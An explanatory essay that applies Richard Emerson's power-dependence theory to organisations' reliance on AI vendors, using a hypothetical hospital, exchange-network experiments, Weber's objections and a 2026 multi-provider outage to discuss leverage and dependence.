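# Power-dependence theory and human reliance on AI systems

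## What does it mean to say that power comes from another's dependence?

Power-dependence theory is a sociological account of where one party's power over another comes from. Richard Emerson, then a sociologist at the University of Cincinnati, published it in 1962. In his view, A has power over B because B wants something that A can give or refuse and that B would find hard to get elsewhere. Emerson worked mostly from research on small groups, but he meant the idea to cover any two people or groups, and his examples include playmates, lovers, and home builders and their lenders. Sociologists and social psychologists have since written extensively about it. People and organisations now rely on AI systems to write, program, advise and handle paperwork, so it makes sense to ask whether that reliance gives anyone power over them.

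On 3 September 2026 some users at Duke University could not get into ChatGPT. In a running service notice, Duke University's *AI* (2026), the IT office warned of problems with ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and any other application that used OpenAI's models. It had no estimate of when service would return. At 11:29 it added that Anthropic's rival system, Claude, was also having problems. Claude was working again by 12:34. SpaceXAI's chatbot, Grok, failed the same morning. Single outages are common, as Walker (2026) pointed out in *Widespread AI outage underway*, but it is unusual for all three systems to go down at once.

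Nobody was exercising power over Duke that morning. OpenAI attributed its failure to a routing error and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). But the people who lost access were briefly in the position they would be in if a provider refused to serve them, and Emerson's theory is about the consequences of being in that position.

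### Emerson's definitions

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power is "a property of the social relation" rather than a personal trait. He criticized colleagues who asked who held power in a town, ranked the residents, and called the ranking a power structure. X may dominate Y and take orders from Z, so "X has power" is empty until someone specifies over whom. Emerson suspected that power in general, with no particular relation attached, was meaningless if taken literally.

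On this view, "How powerful is Anthropic?" has no single answer. The company may have a lot of power over a software firm that built its product on Claude and very little over someone who opens Claude once a month. A landlord whose data centre Anthropic cannot do without may instead have power over Anthropic.

Emerson measured a party's power in a relation by how much the other party depends on it. The dependence of A on B, which he wrote D<sub>ab</sub>, rises with A's "motivational investment" in goals that B can help or hinder, and falls with the availability of those goals outside the relation. In other words, A's dependence reflects how much A wants something and how hard it would be to get elsewhere. "Goals" here include rewards that A gets from the relation without consciously seeking them. Alternatives have to be weighed with their costs. In Emerson's example, an employee with other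 job offers depends less on the current employer if taking one of those jobs would cost little in travel and the like. An offer at the far end of the country reduces that dependence much less. Emerson noted that his two variables closely resemble demand and supply, but he kept the word "dependence" because it applies more widely, for example to a child's dependence on a playmate, where there is no market.

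He then defined the power of A over B, P<sub>ab</sub>, as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. The word "potentially" means that A has this power even when A asks for nothing, though an observer will see it only once A makes a demand that B would rather refuse. Emerson also did not limit A's power to the matter on which B depends. Someone who relies on another person for love and respect may follow that person into crime. By the same reasoning, a software vendor whose customer cannot leave might get not only a higher price but also access to the customer's data or a public endorsement.

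The theory joins the two definitions in a pair of equations:

$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$
$$P_{ba} = D_{ab}$$

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. There are always two equations because dependence nearly always runs both ways, though seldom equally. This kind of power rests on what someone would lose by refusing or leaving. People usually call it leverage, and it exists whether or not anyone intends to use it.

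Emerson defined power through resistance and dependence through wants and alternatives, so his equations are not true by definition. One could in principle measure power and dependence separately and find them unequal. He called the equality a premise. In support he mentioned two experiments, in which people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less the more other groups accepted them. If conformity is a fair stand-in for the group's power over its members, investment and alternatives both affected power in the direction he predicted. But he gave each result one line and no figures, which is not enough to show whether power equals dependence or only rises and falls with it.

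The idea predates Emerson. In 1938 the sociologist Willard Waller, writing about courtship and the family, proposed the principle of least interest: whoever has the least interest in continuing a relationship has the most power in it. Waller's "interest" combines two reasons for staying that Emerson separated, the partner's appeal and the lack of alternatives, and these call for different remedies. A writer, for example, may be devoted to one chatbot and still be able to replace it in five minutes.

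Emerson credited the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, whose 1959 book gave a similar emphasis to power and dependence. In *Comparison processes in social exchange networks*, Schaefer and Kornienko summarise two comparisons that Thibaut and Kelley distinguished. People compare what they get from a relationship with what they could get elsewhere, which affects their commitment, and with a more general standard, which determines their satisfaction. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to dependence, because a customer can be unhappy with a supplier and have nowhere else to go, or happy and free to leave.

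Thibaut and Kelley's line of work adds that dependence rests on what people believe about their alternatives, a point Emerson mostly left for later. In an example from *Interdependence*, a University of Connecticut page on social power, Mary can get certain things she needs only from Abe, while he can get the same things from other people, so she may end up offering to pay for him to go bowling. Mary acts on what she believes her alternatives are, whether or not she is right. People can misjudge their alternatives in either direction. A firm may give in to its AI provider because it has never checked whether a rival would do the job as well. Another may bargain hard because it has a fallback that nobody has tried in years, then find out during an outage that the fallback doesn't work.

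### A hospital and its vendor

Some invented numbers make the definitions easier to handle. A hospital uses an AI system, which it gets from a vendor, to sort arriving patients by urgency. On a scale from 0 to 10 the hospital values this service at 8. At first its nurses still know how to do most of the sorting themselves, and 75% of the service is replaceable. Multiply the value by the share that the hospital could *not* replace:

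$$D_{hv} = 8 \times (1 - 0.75) = 2$$

Over a few years the trained nurses retire or move on, the hospital hires nobody with the same skill, and only 25% of the service is replaceable:

$$D_{hv} = 8 \times (1 - 0.25) = 6$$

The vendor has many customers, and its dependence on the hospital stays at 1. Emerson defined A's power advantage over B as P<sub>ab</sub> minus P<sub>ba</sub>, which equals B's dependence minus A's. The vendor's advantage over the hospital therefore rises from 2 − 1 = 1 to 6 − 1 = 5.

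This change came entirely from the hospital's own staffing. The vendor did nothing to cause it, its product is no better than before, and the hospital doesn't want the product any more than it did. An observer who studied only the vendor would have missed the change.

Emerson also provisionally defined the cohesion of a relation as the average of the two dependences. For the hospital and the vendor, it rises from 1.5 to 3.5. Cohesion in this sense measures how strongly the two parties' needs hold them together. It has little to do with goodwill, and it can rise while one of them grows more resentful.

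The 5 comes from multiplying the two variables, which is only an illustration. Emerson wrote that how they combine was an empirical question, and he committed himself only to the direction of each one's effect. Multiplying has the merit that dependence falls to zero if the hospital stops caring about the service or can replace all of it. Emerson's phrase "inversely proportional", taken literally, means dividing the value by the replaceable share. Dependence then rises from about 10.7 to 32, and grows without limit as the last alternative disappears. If we instead average the value with the difficulty of replacement, both out of 10, dependence rises from 5.25 to 7.75, and the vendor's advantage grows by 2.5 instead of 4. The vendor gains under all of these rules, but by different amounts, so the example can show only whether its advantage grows or shrinks, not by how much.

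Subtracting one dependence from the other also assumes that the hospital's 6 and the vendor's 1 are on the same scale. The natural scale would be resistance, meaning how much cost or trouble each party would accept before walking away. Resistance can be measured in principle, but doing so is awkward in practice, and Emerson thought no single measure was right for every setting. The figures in his own paper, for a group of five members, are also hypothetical.

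The two variables also come to affect each other. Emerson observed in a footnote that a group's sense of which roles are important grows out of earlier scarcity in those roles. If the same is true of services, the hospital's value of 8 will rise. Once nobody on the ward can sort patients unaided, managers may well consider the system more vital than when it was a convenience. A value of 9 would put the hospital's dependence at 6.75.

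### Why equal power does not cancel out

Suppose the hospital becomes the vendor's largest customer and the one it shows to every prospective buyer, so that the vendor's dependence also rises to 6. The power advantage is now zero, but Emerson argued that power is still present in the relation.

Emerson asked readers to compare two balanced pairs, a couple of casual friends and Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, the Chicago students who committed a murder together in 1924. Neither pair necessarily had a dominant member, but Leopold and Loeb may each have had profound control over the other, and Emerson thought that both might even be said to be controlled by the relation itself. The hospital and its vendor could likewise have a relation in which both dependences are 6 or one in which both are 1. The power advantage is zero in either case, but cohesion is 6 in the first and 1 in the second. In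 the first, the vendor could push through a price rise that the hospital hates, and the hospital could make the vendor keep an old version running for years at a loss. In the second, either side would leave if the other made such a demand.

Two parties who badly need each other can each make the other do things it would rather not do. So even if AI companies need their customers as much as the customers need them, as people are often reassured, this shows only that neither side has the advantage. An unequal relation can become balanced because the weaker side becomes less dependent or because the stronger side becomes more dependent. Emerson expected unequal relations to set off changes, some of which reduce the advantage while others only make complying less painful.

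### Dependence on which thing?

Emerson measured availability "outside of the A-B relation", so how available the alternatives are depends on what counts as the other party. With AI, the other party could be at least three things: one model, one provider, or AI of any kind.

In another version of the hospital example, the nurses have left, the vendor still runs an older model, and a rival vendor now sells a system that would work with the hospital's records. The hospital's valuation stays at 8.

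| What the hospital loses | What is left to do the sorting | Share replaceable | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's newest model | The older model, the rival's system, remaining staff | 90% | 0.8 |
| Everything from this vendor | The rival's system, remaining staff | 75% | 2 |
| AI of any kind | Remaining staff | 25% | 6 |

The numbers rise or stay the same down the table because each wider loss removes some of the alternatives that remained after the narrower one. A hospital can therefore care little which model it uses and worry little about losing its vendor, yet be unable to run its emergency department without AI.

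In Emerson's equations, power belongs to a person or group that can grant or deny what someone else depends on. In the middle row that is the vendor, but in the bottom row there may be nobody. If ten vendors compete and any of them would gladly take the hospital as a customer, its heavy dependence on AI gives none of them much leverage. The 6 corresponds to somebody's power only when somebody can withhold all AI at once, whether that is the vendors acting together, a government that can order them to stop, or a supplier on whom they all rely. (Whether an AI system could itself hold this power is a separate question.) Much loose talk about society's dependence on AI treats a need for AI, the bottom row, as if it were dependence on a particular company, the middle row.

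The outages roughly illustrate the difference. When ChatGPT failed alone on another occasion, Claude and Google's Gemini saw minor spikes in traffic and most rival services stayed up, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*. Users who could switch depended on OpenAI only as far as switching was a nuisance. On 3 September, the usual alternatives were failing too. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no evidence of a shared cause, but noted that separate failures in the same few hours leave an organisation with much the same problem as failures with a common cause.

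SpaceXAI said that its computing centre in Memphis had gone down, and apologised to the "compute partners" affected. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, Anthropic had agreed some months earlier to rent all the capacity of one of SpaceXAI's data centres. Nobody had publicly confirmed that the Memphis outage caused Claude's failure, and Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But if two rivals rely on the same supplier, a customer who counts each as the fallback for the other overestimates their alternatives.

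Users on X suggested a second possibility, also unconfirmed, that people locked out of Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT in such numbers that it failed under the load. This does not obviously fit OpenAI's account of a routing error. Even if it is false, a fallback that would serve one hospital may not serve every hospital on the same morning, so the share that one customer can replace alone overstates the share that all of them can replace together.

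Dependence on a single provider can also build up through ordinary use. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies Emerson's theory to assistants that remember their users, and treats access to a shared history as the resource at stake. If that history is not portable, a user who changes provider loses the accumulated routines and context, so a rival's product that is just as good on its first day may still be a worse replacement than it looks. In the hospital example, if the vendor's system has been adjusted to local patients over years and those adjustments cannot be transferred, the replaceable share might be 50% instead of 75%, and dependence on the vendor would be 4.

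A hospital's dependence also varies with how much time it has to adjust. The September outages lasted two to three hours, and in that time a hospital has only the staff on shift. In two years it could train new nurses or move to the rival. A vendor that can cut off the service tonight therefore has more power over the hospital than one whose contract requires a year's notice, even if the product, rival and staff are the same.

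## Does dependence shift outcomes when nobody plans to use it?

The hospital's vendor gained its advantage without doing anything, and it might keep it for years without asking for more. Emerson did not expect such restraint to last, and he explained why with a story about three children.

Emerson imagined two playmates, A and B, who love playing together, are equally good at it, and have nobody else to play with. Because they depend on each other equally, they arrive at fair rules such as taking turns. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. When A plays with C, B has nobody to play with. B begins to feel how much A's company matters and agrees to games that B would once have refused. Eventually, A notices how often B agrees. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, "without any of these parties necessarily 'understanding' what is going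 on".

A goes to C's house because C is fun, and B's lonely afternoon is a side effect. Emerson thought that A and B would later realize which of them has the upper hand, and that their self-images would then keep the pattern going. The pattern may therefore become deliberate even though nobody planned it at first. This is only a prediction, as Emerson reported no observations of children.

### Laboratory networks

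Emerson and the sociologist Karen Cook later tested the idea on people bargaining for points. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016), in *Social Exchange Networks*, reviewed this research and described the design that became standard. Experimenters randomly assign each participant a fixed position in a network. Linked participants negotiate over how to divide a fixed number of points, exchanging offers until they agree or run out of time. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything from that negotiation. In most of these experiments each person can make only one deal per round, so if A deals with C, B cannot deal with A, as in the story.

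Cook and Emerson's 1978 experiment compared two networks in which all participants had the same number of possible partners. In the balanced network every deal was equally valuable, while in the unbalanced network deals with one central person were worth more than deals among the others. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, the gap between the central person's earnings and everyone else's shrank to a very low level in the balanced network but persisted in the unbalanced one. In the story, A could gain the upper hand over B by having better playmates, even without having more of them. *The value of exchange*, by the sociologist Linda Molm and colleagues, later reported a similar result. A person's power over a partner grew with the value of that person's other exchanges, and this value mattered about as much as whether other partners were available at all.

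In 1983 Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi ran an experiment on a five-person network. Bonacich, in *Power and Centrality*, took the study as evidence that the most central people in a network are not necessarily the most successful at bargaining.

Dependence can shift outcomes without anyone planning to use it, as in a line of five people who can each deal only with a neighbour, once per round. The middle person can deal only with the second or fourth person, and each of them can turn instead to the person at their end of the line, who has no other possible partner. The first, third and fifth people are therefore competing for two partners.

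Experimenters in this field choose whether to tell participants what others earn, what the network looks like and where they stand in it. Cook and her colleagues restricted this information in their 1983 study, and Neuhofer and colleagues explain that the aim was to limit the effect of people's preference for fair divisions. This design best suits the question of unplanned advantage, because people who cannot see the network can hardly exploit their place in it on purpose. By using it, the researchers also acknowledged that visible inequality might have changed how people bargained. Many later experimenters instead told participants the sum at stake, the shape of the network and their own position.

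Knowing that a partner has no alternatives might lead the better-placed person to take more or to take less, because they can press harder but can also see that the partner is getting a poor deal. A vendor's sales staff usually have some idea which customers can't easily leave, so the 1983 participants are a better model of the hospital's first years with its vendor than of a contract renewal ten years later.

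### How A can gain without seeing the network

Bargainers can exploit a position they know nothing about by reacting to their own last result. Bonacich (2011), in *Exchange Networks*, published a small simulation based on the 1983 study. Linked actors bargain over 24 points, and each can make one deal per round. Their only rule, which makes no reference to the network, is to offer more after a round without a deal and less after a round with one.

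Suppose A is linked to B and C, who are not linked to each other. Everyone starts by offering an even split, and offers then change by one point at a time. A makes a deal when someone offers at least what A is asking. If B and C tie, A deals with B.

| Round | A asks for | B offers A | C offers A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | A gets 12 from B |
| 2 | 13 | 11 | 13 | A gets 13 from C |
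| 3 | 14 | 12 | 12 | No deal |
| 4 | 13 | 13 | 13 | A gets 13 from B |
| 5 | 14 | 12 | 14 | A gets 14 from C |
| 6 | 15 | 13 | 13 | No deal |
| 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 | A gets 14 from B |
| 8 | 15 | 13 | 15 | A gets 15 from C |

The cycle repeats every three rounds, with A's share one point higher each time, and by round 32 A is taking 23 of the 24 points. If C is removed and A and B follow the same rule, they ask too much after every deal, fail to agree, and go back to 12 each, so the split never drifts.

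A's gain depends on both A's position and A's habit of asking for more after a success. If A just accepts the better offer each round, B and C still outbid each other a little, but A alternates between getting 12 and 13 forever. Something on A's side has to make the higher demands, but A doesn't have to know why they work or want to dominate anyone.

### Why people rarely punish

People don't use every advantage in this way. Molm spent ten years comparing the power to reward with the power to punish, and reported the results in a book (1997; online 2010). In the first phase, five experiments compared equivalent structures of the two (Molm, 2010, *The early research*). Emerson had assumed that people who have an advantage use it. Molm's participants did so when they could reward, but people in all positions seldom punished (Molm, 1997, *The structural determination of power use*). Even those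 with a strong incentive to punish rarely did, and the punishment they did use declined before it could change the partner's behaviour.

Her explanation starts from the side effect in the children's story. When A spends a round with C, B goes without A's rewards, even though A only wanted what C had to give. Molm says that a structural advantage "induces" the use of reward power in this sense. Punishment has no such side effect, because going off with C doesn't take away anything B already had. To coerce B, A has to notice that B has stopped giving rewards, punish B for it, and do so consistently enough for B to see the connection.

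That explains why people would coerce clumsily, but not why they would rarely do it at all. *Dependence and risk* (Molm, 1997) adds that people fear what they might lose. A punished partner can punish back or stop giving the rewards they had been giving. The participants with the most to gain from coercion were those at a disadvantage in rewards, but they also most needed the partner they would be provoking. *The effects of coercion* (Molm, 1997) lists this dependence, fear of loss and norms of fairness as the things that held them back.

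Molm then changed the conditions to see whether punishment was weak in itself or weak because people avoided it. In one experiment, a structural advantage led people to use whichever power they had, and reward and punishment then had equal effects on the distribution of exchange. In another, she removed the risk of retaliation, and people punished more and gained more from it. Both results suggest that avoidance was a large part of the reason punishment had been weak. It is less clear from these results how well frequent coercion works between people who can retaliate, as they can in most relationships outside the laboratory. Many theorists think coercion becomes less effective the more people use it.

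The form of exchange matters as well. In the standard bargaining experiment, the two sides agree on binding terms. Molm mostly studied reciprocal exchange, in which people do things for one another without knowing whether or when they will get anything back. In *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, she and two colleagues predicted that people would use power less in reciprocal exchange. Their experiment supported the reasoning behind the prediction but only some of its details. If the prediction is roughly right, bargaining experiments may exaggerate how much colleagues who do each other favours use their power over one another. They should be a closer guide to a hospital signing a contract.

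### Rival accounts of the bargain

Researchers agree that people in stronger bargaining positions get more, but they disagree about why and how much more. Cook and Yamagishi developed Emerson's idea into equi-dependence theory, which predicts that two people will agree on the split where each would lose the same amount if the deal fell through. Suppose A and B are dividing 24 points, A could get 10 from somebody else, and B has no other offer. If A's share is x, A would lose x − 10 without the deal and B would lose 24 − x. These are equal when x is 17, so A gets 17 and B gets 7.

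The other offer of 10 was an assumption. If that offer comes from C, who also has only A to deal with, A can use the 17 from B as a fallback when bargaining with C. The same arithmetic then gives A 20.5 from C. Using that as a fallback with B gives A 22.25, and repeating the process brings A's share closer to 24. Calculating from the theory therefore gives the same outcome that the simulated actors reach by trial and error.

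David Willer, Barry Markovsky and others developed network exchange theory as a rival to power-dependence theory and a critique of it. They emphasize exclusion, meaning a person's chance of ending a round with no deal. When A is between B and C, A can always make a deal, and either B or C is always left out. Neuhofer and colleagues credit this group with distinguishing strong-power networks, where well-placed people can take far more, from weak-power networks, where profits are more even. A line of four people is a weak-power network. The two at the ends risk exclusion and the two in the middle don't, but the ends still have some bargaining power because a person in the middle may do better by dealing with them than by competing for the other middle person.

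A later version adds resistance. Each side compares the most it could hope for with what it would get if talks broke down:

$$R_A = \frac{P_A^{max} - P_A}{P_A - P_A^{con}}$$

Here P<sub>A</sub> is A's share in the proposed deal, the "max" term is A's best possible share, and the "con" term is what A gets if they fail to agree. B has a matching expression, and the predicted deal makes the two expressions equal. In an isolated pair, each person can win at most 23 points and gets nothing if they fail to agree, so the prediction is 12 points each. If A has a fallback of 10 and B still hopes for 23, the prediction for A is about 15, compared with 17 under equi-dependence. If B realises that A will not take less than 11, B can hope for at most 13, and the prediction for A also becomes 17.

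How far the two theories disagree depends on what people in weak positions expect. Emanuelson (2020), in *Current Research in Social Psychology*, notes that the shape of the network affects how people assess both the best and the worst outcome, and one group of researchers sets these figures from each position's likelihood of getting a deal. That group also found that counting each person's partners made their predictions more exact. They reasoned that people with many partners might win more per deal but make fewer deals, because others expect them to drive a hard bargain.

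Comparisons so far favour theories based on exclusion and resistance over equi-dependence. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a 2008 test of ten theories by Willer and Emanuelson, in which a model combining exclusion with resistance came first and equi-dependence ninth. Willer had helped devise the winning model, which is a reason for some caution, but ninth out of ten is a poor result even in a rival's test. The dispute is over exact shares, so it gives little reason to doubt that dependence moves shares in the direction Emerson expected.

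The timing of deals complicates all of these predictions. In the line of four, if the third person settles with the fourth, the second can deal only with the first. Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt argued that people who foresee this should accept more equal splits while they still have the better position. Most of the theories also become too complex to calculate beyond about twelve people, so it is uncertain whether they apply to a market with thousands of customers.

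### From playmates to providers

The experiments depend heavily on the limit of one deal per round. A software vendor can usually serve one hospital without turning away another, so no customer is left out as B was, provided the vendor has enough capacity for everyone. When something runs short, some customers lose out again. If the vendor has too few engineers and sends them to its largest customer first, a smaller hospital waits longer for repairs, and its managers may learn to ask for less and put up with more, even if nobody at the vendor intends that.

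At signing, the hospital needs only one system for sorting patients, so all but one of the competing vendors will get nothing. This exclusion gives the hospital an advantage. A few years later, the nurses are gone and the system has been adapted to local patients, so rivals can no longer bid on equal terms and the hospital is the one that would be left without a deal.

The vendor could use that position as mechanically as the simulation did. Many firms could adopt a rule of raising the price a little after each renewal and cutting it when customers leave. A vendor that applied this rule to each customer separately would keep raising the hospital's price until the hospital objected. A hospital whose dependence had risen from 2 to 6 would object much later, so it would pay more even if the vendor's sales staff did not know that the nurses had retired.

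Cutting the hospital off to force a concession is still the withholding of a reward in Molm's terms, but a vendor that can serve everyone only does it deliberately. It has to watch how the hospital reacts and risk losing revenue and the trust of other customers. Molm attributed the rarity of punishment to these features, so her results give some reason to expect providers to use this threat less often than their advantage would allow. The parallel is loose, because *A theory of coercion in social exchange* (Molm, 2010) covers only settings in which people can neither change the structure nor avoid a partner's rewards and punishments, whereas a hospital could at least hire nurses again.

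In all these experiments, the person with the advantage was also trying to get more points. The researchers mostly assumed this, and the rival school makes it explicit. Emanuelson (2020), in *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure*, argues that structure doesn't directly affect what people do. It gives their relations possible outcomes that they value, and they pursue those outcomes. So even when nobody planned to dominate, people were still pursuing something they wanted.

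A vendor that wants revenue fits this description, and so would an AI agent that a firm had set to get the best price it could. An assistant that answers everyone's questions on the same terms is more like the A who never raises a demand. People may come to depend on it heavily, but unless it can have aims of its own, any drift in the terms will come from the company that sets them.

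## Is being needed enough to have power?

Emerson's equations seem to imply that anyone whom others badly need has power over them. The German sociologist Max Weber had already given a reason to doubt this. In *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society*, he asked whether officials gain power because modern states cannot do without them. Some in the labour movement made a similar argument about workers. Weber answered that if being indispensable were enough, slaves would have held power wherever free people thought work dishonourable, because slaves were at least as indispensable there as officials and workers were in his own day.

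Weber said that being needed doesn't decide who has power, but he didn't say that it never helps. He also left open whether the power of officials was growing everywhere. His point is still awkward for Emerson's theory, because an owner who would be ruined without slaves looks very dependent on them, yet the slaves were plainly not in charge.

Water raises a similar difficulty, because people need it more than they need any company's product, yet it has no power over them. Emerson could reply that his theory covers only people and groups. That is correct, but it leaves out that the need for water has often put people under somebody's power. Weber traced ancient Egypt's administration of scribes and officials to the need to regulate water for the whole country. Once officials managed the water, a farmer who needed it had a reason to stay on good terms with them. Weber thought that modern communications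 often play a similar role, and that the modern Western state could be run as it was only because it controlled the telegraph, the mails and the railways.

### What the slave stands to lose

Emerson always wrote two equations, one for each party's power over the other, but Weber's example covers only the owner's need. As an invented example, if an owner values a slave's labour at 8 out of 10 and could replace 90% of that value by buying another slave, the owner's dependence on this slave is 0.8. The slave values staying alive and unharmed at 10 and, while captive, has no other way to secure it, so the slave's dependence is 10. The owner therefore has a power advantage of 9.2.

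The owner's dependence is so low because slaves were indispensable as a class, while each of them was replaceable. If all the owner's slaves refused to work together, and the owner could buy no others, the owner's dependence would rise to 8. The owner would still have the advantage, but a much smaller one, and the slaves would have had to organise under the owner's eye to get that far. (Hegel's account of master and servant is about a different gain, the self-awareness that the servant acquires by working.)

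Weber's remarks on officials fit Emerson's theory better than his remark about slaves suggests. Weber wrote that a monarch can easily replace an inconvenient official because other people are always waiting for promotion. Only officials with property can afford to risk their posts, so rulers gain power by recruiting people without property. In Emerson's terms, the queue for promotion lowers the monarch's dependence on any one official, and the lack of other income raises the official's dependence on the monarch.

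This reply to Weber has a drawback, because it treats being left unharmed as something the owner supplies. Patterson, in *Slavery in Human History*, described slavery as a condition of powerlessness that requires continuous, naked violence. A hospital needs its vendor because the vendor has something useful, whereas a slave needs the owner's restraint only because the owner is dangerous. Emerson called both dependence. He thought this broad idea covered most, if not all, of the forms of power that John French and Bertram Raven had listed in *The Bases of Social Power*, including coercion.

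Others have found this kind of stretching harder to accept. Baldwin (1978), in *Power and Social Exchange*, discussed whether a robber who says "your money or your life" is offering an exchange. The victim can be described as buying their own survival, but people object to this. Baldwin suggested that time may be part of the reason. A mugging is over before the victim stops taking survival for granted, whereas airline passengers held by hijackers may come to expect death and then thank their captors for sparing them. How much someone "gets" from not being harmed therefore depends on what they have learned to expect. The reply to Weber holds if threatened harm counts as a kind of dependence, but then most of the owner's power comes from violence and very little from the owner's usefulness.

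The figure of 9.2 also depends on measuring the two dependences on a common scale. Baldwin denied that power has such a scale, since no unit like money converts A's ability to get B to play the piano into B's ability to get A to rake the yard. He preferred to state what each party can get the other to do. Weber's puzzle can also be answered in those terms. An owner could make a slave do almost any work, and a slave who refused alone could expect punishment or sale.

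### What a supplier is free to refuse

Emerson wrote that each party in a relation can to some degree "grant or deny" what the other wants, but his two variables for dependence don't include this ability. By those variables alone, a hospital depends on its local electricity company about as heavily as it depends on anyone. His equations would then imply that the company has enormous power over the hospital, which it doesn't seem to have.

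Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik addressed this question in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding book of resource dependence theory, which applies Emerson's idea to organisations and the outside resources they need. According to Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, they traced one organisation's dependence on another to three things: the importance of the resource, the other organisation's discretion over who gets it and how they use it, and the lack of alternatives. Jaquette's example of limited discretion is the electricity company, which cannot simply refuse to sell.

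A defender of Emerson could say that the hospital depends on the company only for what the company is free to decide, such as how soon it connects a new wing. For the supply itself, the hospital depends on whoever could change the company's duty to serve. This seems the better reading because it follows from his phrase "grant or deny", but a reader who used only his two variables would miss it.

In Pfeffer and Salancik's theory, a resource's importance has two parts. The first is the share of an organisation's inputs or outputs that the exchange makes up. Steel is a much larger share for a car maker than for a computer maker. The second is criticality, or whether the organisation could keep going without the resource. Electricity is a small part of most offices' spending, but most offices stop without it. A hospital could therefore seriously underestimate its dependence on an AI vendor if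 it looked only at the size of the bill.

An organisation can have discretion over a resource without owning it. It may have the right to make the rules for its use, or a place in the process that allocates it. Weber argued in his chapter that a bureaucracy's officials do not rule merely because they are needed. The people they govern cannot replace the bureaucracy, and chaos follows if its officials stop work. But one official normally cannot start or stop it, and all of them have an interest in keeping it running. It works for anyone who gains control of it, so an occupying enemy needs to change only the top officials. Bismarck, who had removed every independent statesman from among his ministers, was surprised to find after his retirement that they carried on without him.

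People have fewer alternatives when few organisations control a resource, which can happen when the market is concentrated, suppliers form a cartel or regulation limits who may supply it. The same applies to information. Weber thought an absolute monarch was in one sense the weakest of all rulers against expert officials, because he learned about the country only from them, while a constitutional king could also draw on public criticism. For example, officials ignored Frederick the Great's decrees on abolishing serfdom, treating them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

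### How junior staff become hard to refuse

Slaves did not all hold the same position. *Economy and Society* refers to people who did the work that free people avoided, but *Slavery and the Early State in Africa* describes Ottoman slaves who served in government and in elite military units, some of whom rose to wealth and power. The mothers of Ottoman princes were slave concubines, and they often managed their sons' early careers. The state relied on both the slaves who rose and those who did not, so neither legal status nor usefulness explains the difference in their power. The slaves who rose could affect what rulers knew, whom they met and whether their orders were carried out.

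The sociologist David Mechanic (1962) explained in similar terms the power of secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates, who have little or no formal authority. He argued that their power comes from access to and control over people, information and "instrumentalities", which include equipment and other means of getting work done. For example, a secretary who decides who sees the director controls something that senior managers want, even though the director formally makes all the decisions.

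Mechanic hypothesised that other conditions affect how much power this access gives. People would have more power if they are hard to replace, hold a central position, have been in the organisation long enough to learn how it works, or can form coalitions. It would also matter whether they put in effort, take an interest and are willing to use their power, and whether others regard their influence as legitimate. Some of these conditions describe the person rather than the relation, and Emerson wanted to keep personal attributes out of the theory. Willingness, for example, affects whether someone uses power and needn't change how much they have.

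Suppose one junior clerk in the hospital maintains the link between the patient records and the AI system that sorts arriving patients, and nobody else knows how the link works. If a manager orders a change, the clerk can say that it is difficult or will take three weeks, without refusing, and the manager cannot tell whether this is true. This leverage comes from knowledge that the managers cannot get from anyone else, and it would mostly vanish if a colleague learned the job. The clerk's rank doesn't explain it, and neither does the importance of the AI system, since the nurses also use the system every day without gaining the same leverage.

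### Is the theory circular?

Someone could defend Emerson against any counterexample by adjusting the account of who depends on whom. If slaves obeyed, they must have been the more dependent party. If a hospital accepts its vendor's terms, the vendor must have had power, so the hospital must have been dependent. This defense can never turn out wrong, so it explains nothing. According to Baldwin, the sociologist Peter Blau had a related concern about exchange theory, and rejected a concept of social exchange broad enough to include power partly because it might make his theory tautological.

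Emerson's definitions leave some room for circular reasoning. He held that any working measure of A's power must refer to changes in B's conduct that result from A's demands, so compliance is the natural evidence of power. The reasoning becomes circular only if compliance is also used as evidence of dependence. Inferring dependence from compliance would also give wrong answers, because French and Raven, like Emerson, held that people may use less power than they have. If a vendor never makes an unwelcome demand, an observer would see no compliance and wrongly conclude that the hospital doesn't depend on the vendor.

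To avoid this, an observer can measure the hospital's dependence before the vendor asks for anything. The hospital could run one shift without the system and record how much longer patients wait. It could also ask a rival for a delivery date and a price that includes moving its records. These figures show what the hospital would lose, without relying on how it behaves towards the vendor.

The vendor's power needs a separate test, in which the vendor asks for something the hospital would otherwise refuse, such as permission to reuse patient data. Baldwin pointed out that asking whether someone is "willing" makes little sense until we name a price. Few professors would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but most would for a million. So the test should measure the largest demand the hospital accepts before it leaves the vendor. Comparing the result with that of hospitals that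 could easily leave would show how much of the vendor's power comes from dependence. If the dependent hospitals gave up no more than the others, Emerson would be wrong about them.

The laboratory networks passed a test of this form because the experimenters fixed everyone's position before anyone earned a point. Outside the laboratory, the order of events is harder to establish. *Interpersonal Power*, a review by Sturm and Antonakis (2015), names measurement and endogeneity among the "tough issues" that scholars usually avoid. Endogeneity means, roughly, that the supposed cause is partly an effect. For example, a hospital that has followed its vendor's advice for years may have cut its nursing staff on that advice, in which case its compliance would have helped produce its dependence. A cleaner test would use a change in the alternatives that neither side caused, such as a rival vendor's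 bankruptcy.

One of Emerson's own results shows why separate measurement matters. He reported that people generally conformed less to a group when other groups accepted them, but that a group's most valued members conformed strongly *only if* other groups valued them too. In his explanation, the group gives special status to valued members who might leave, and they conform to keep it. This may well be right, but the account uses outside options to explain both more and less conformity, so it needs evidence that the group did give these members extra status. Emerson's one-line summary provides none.

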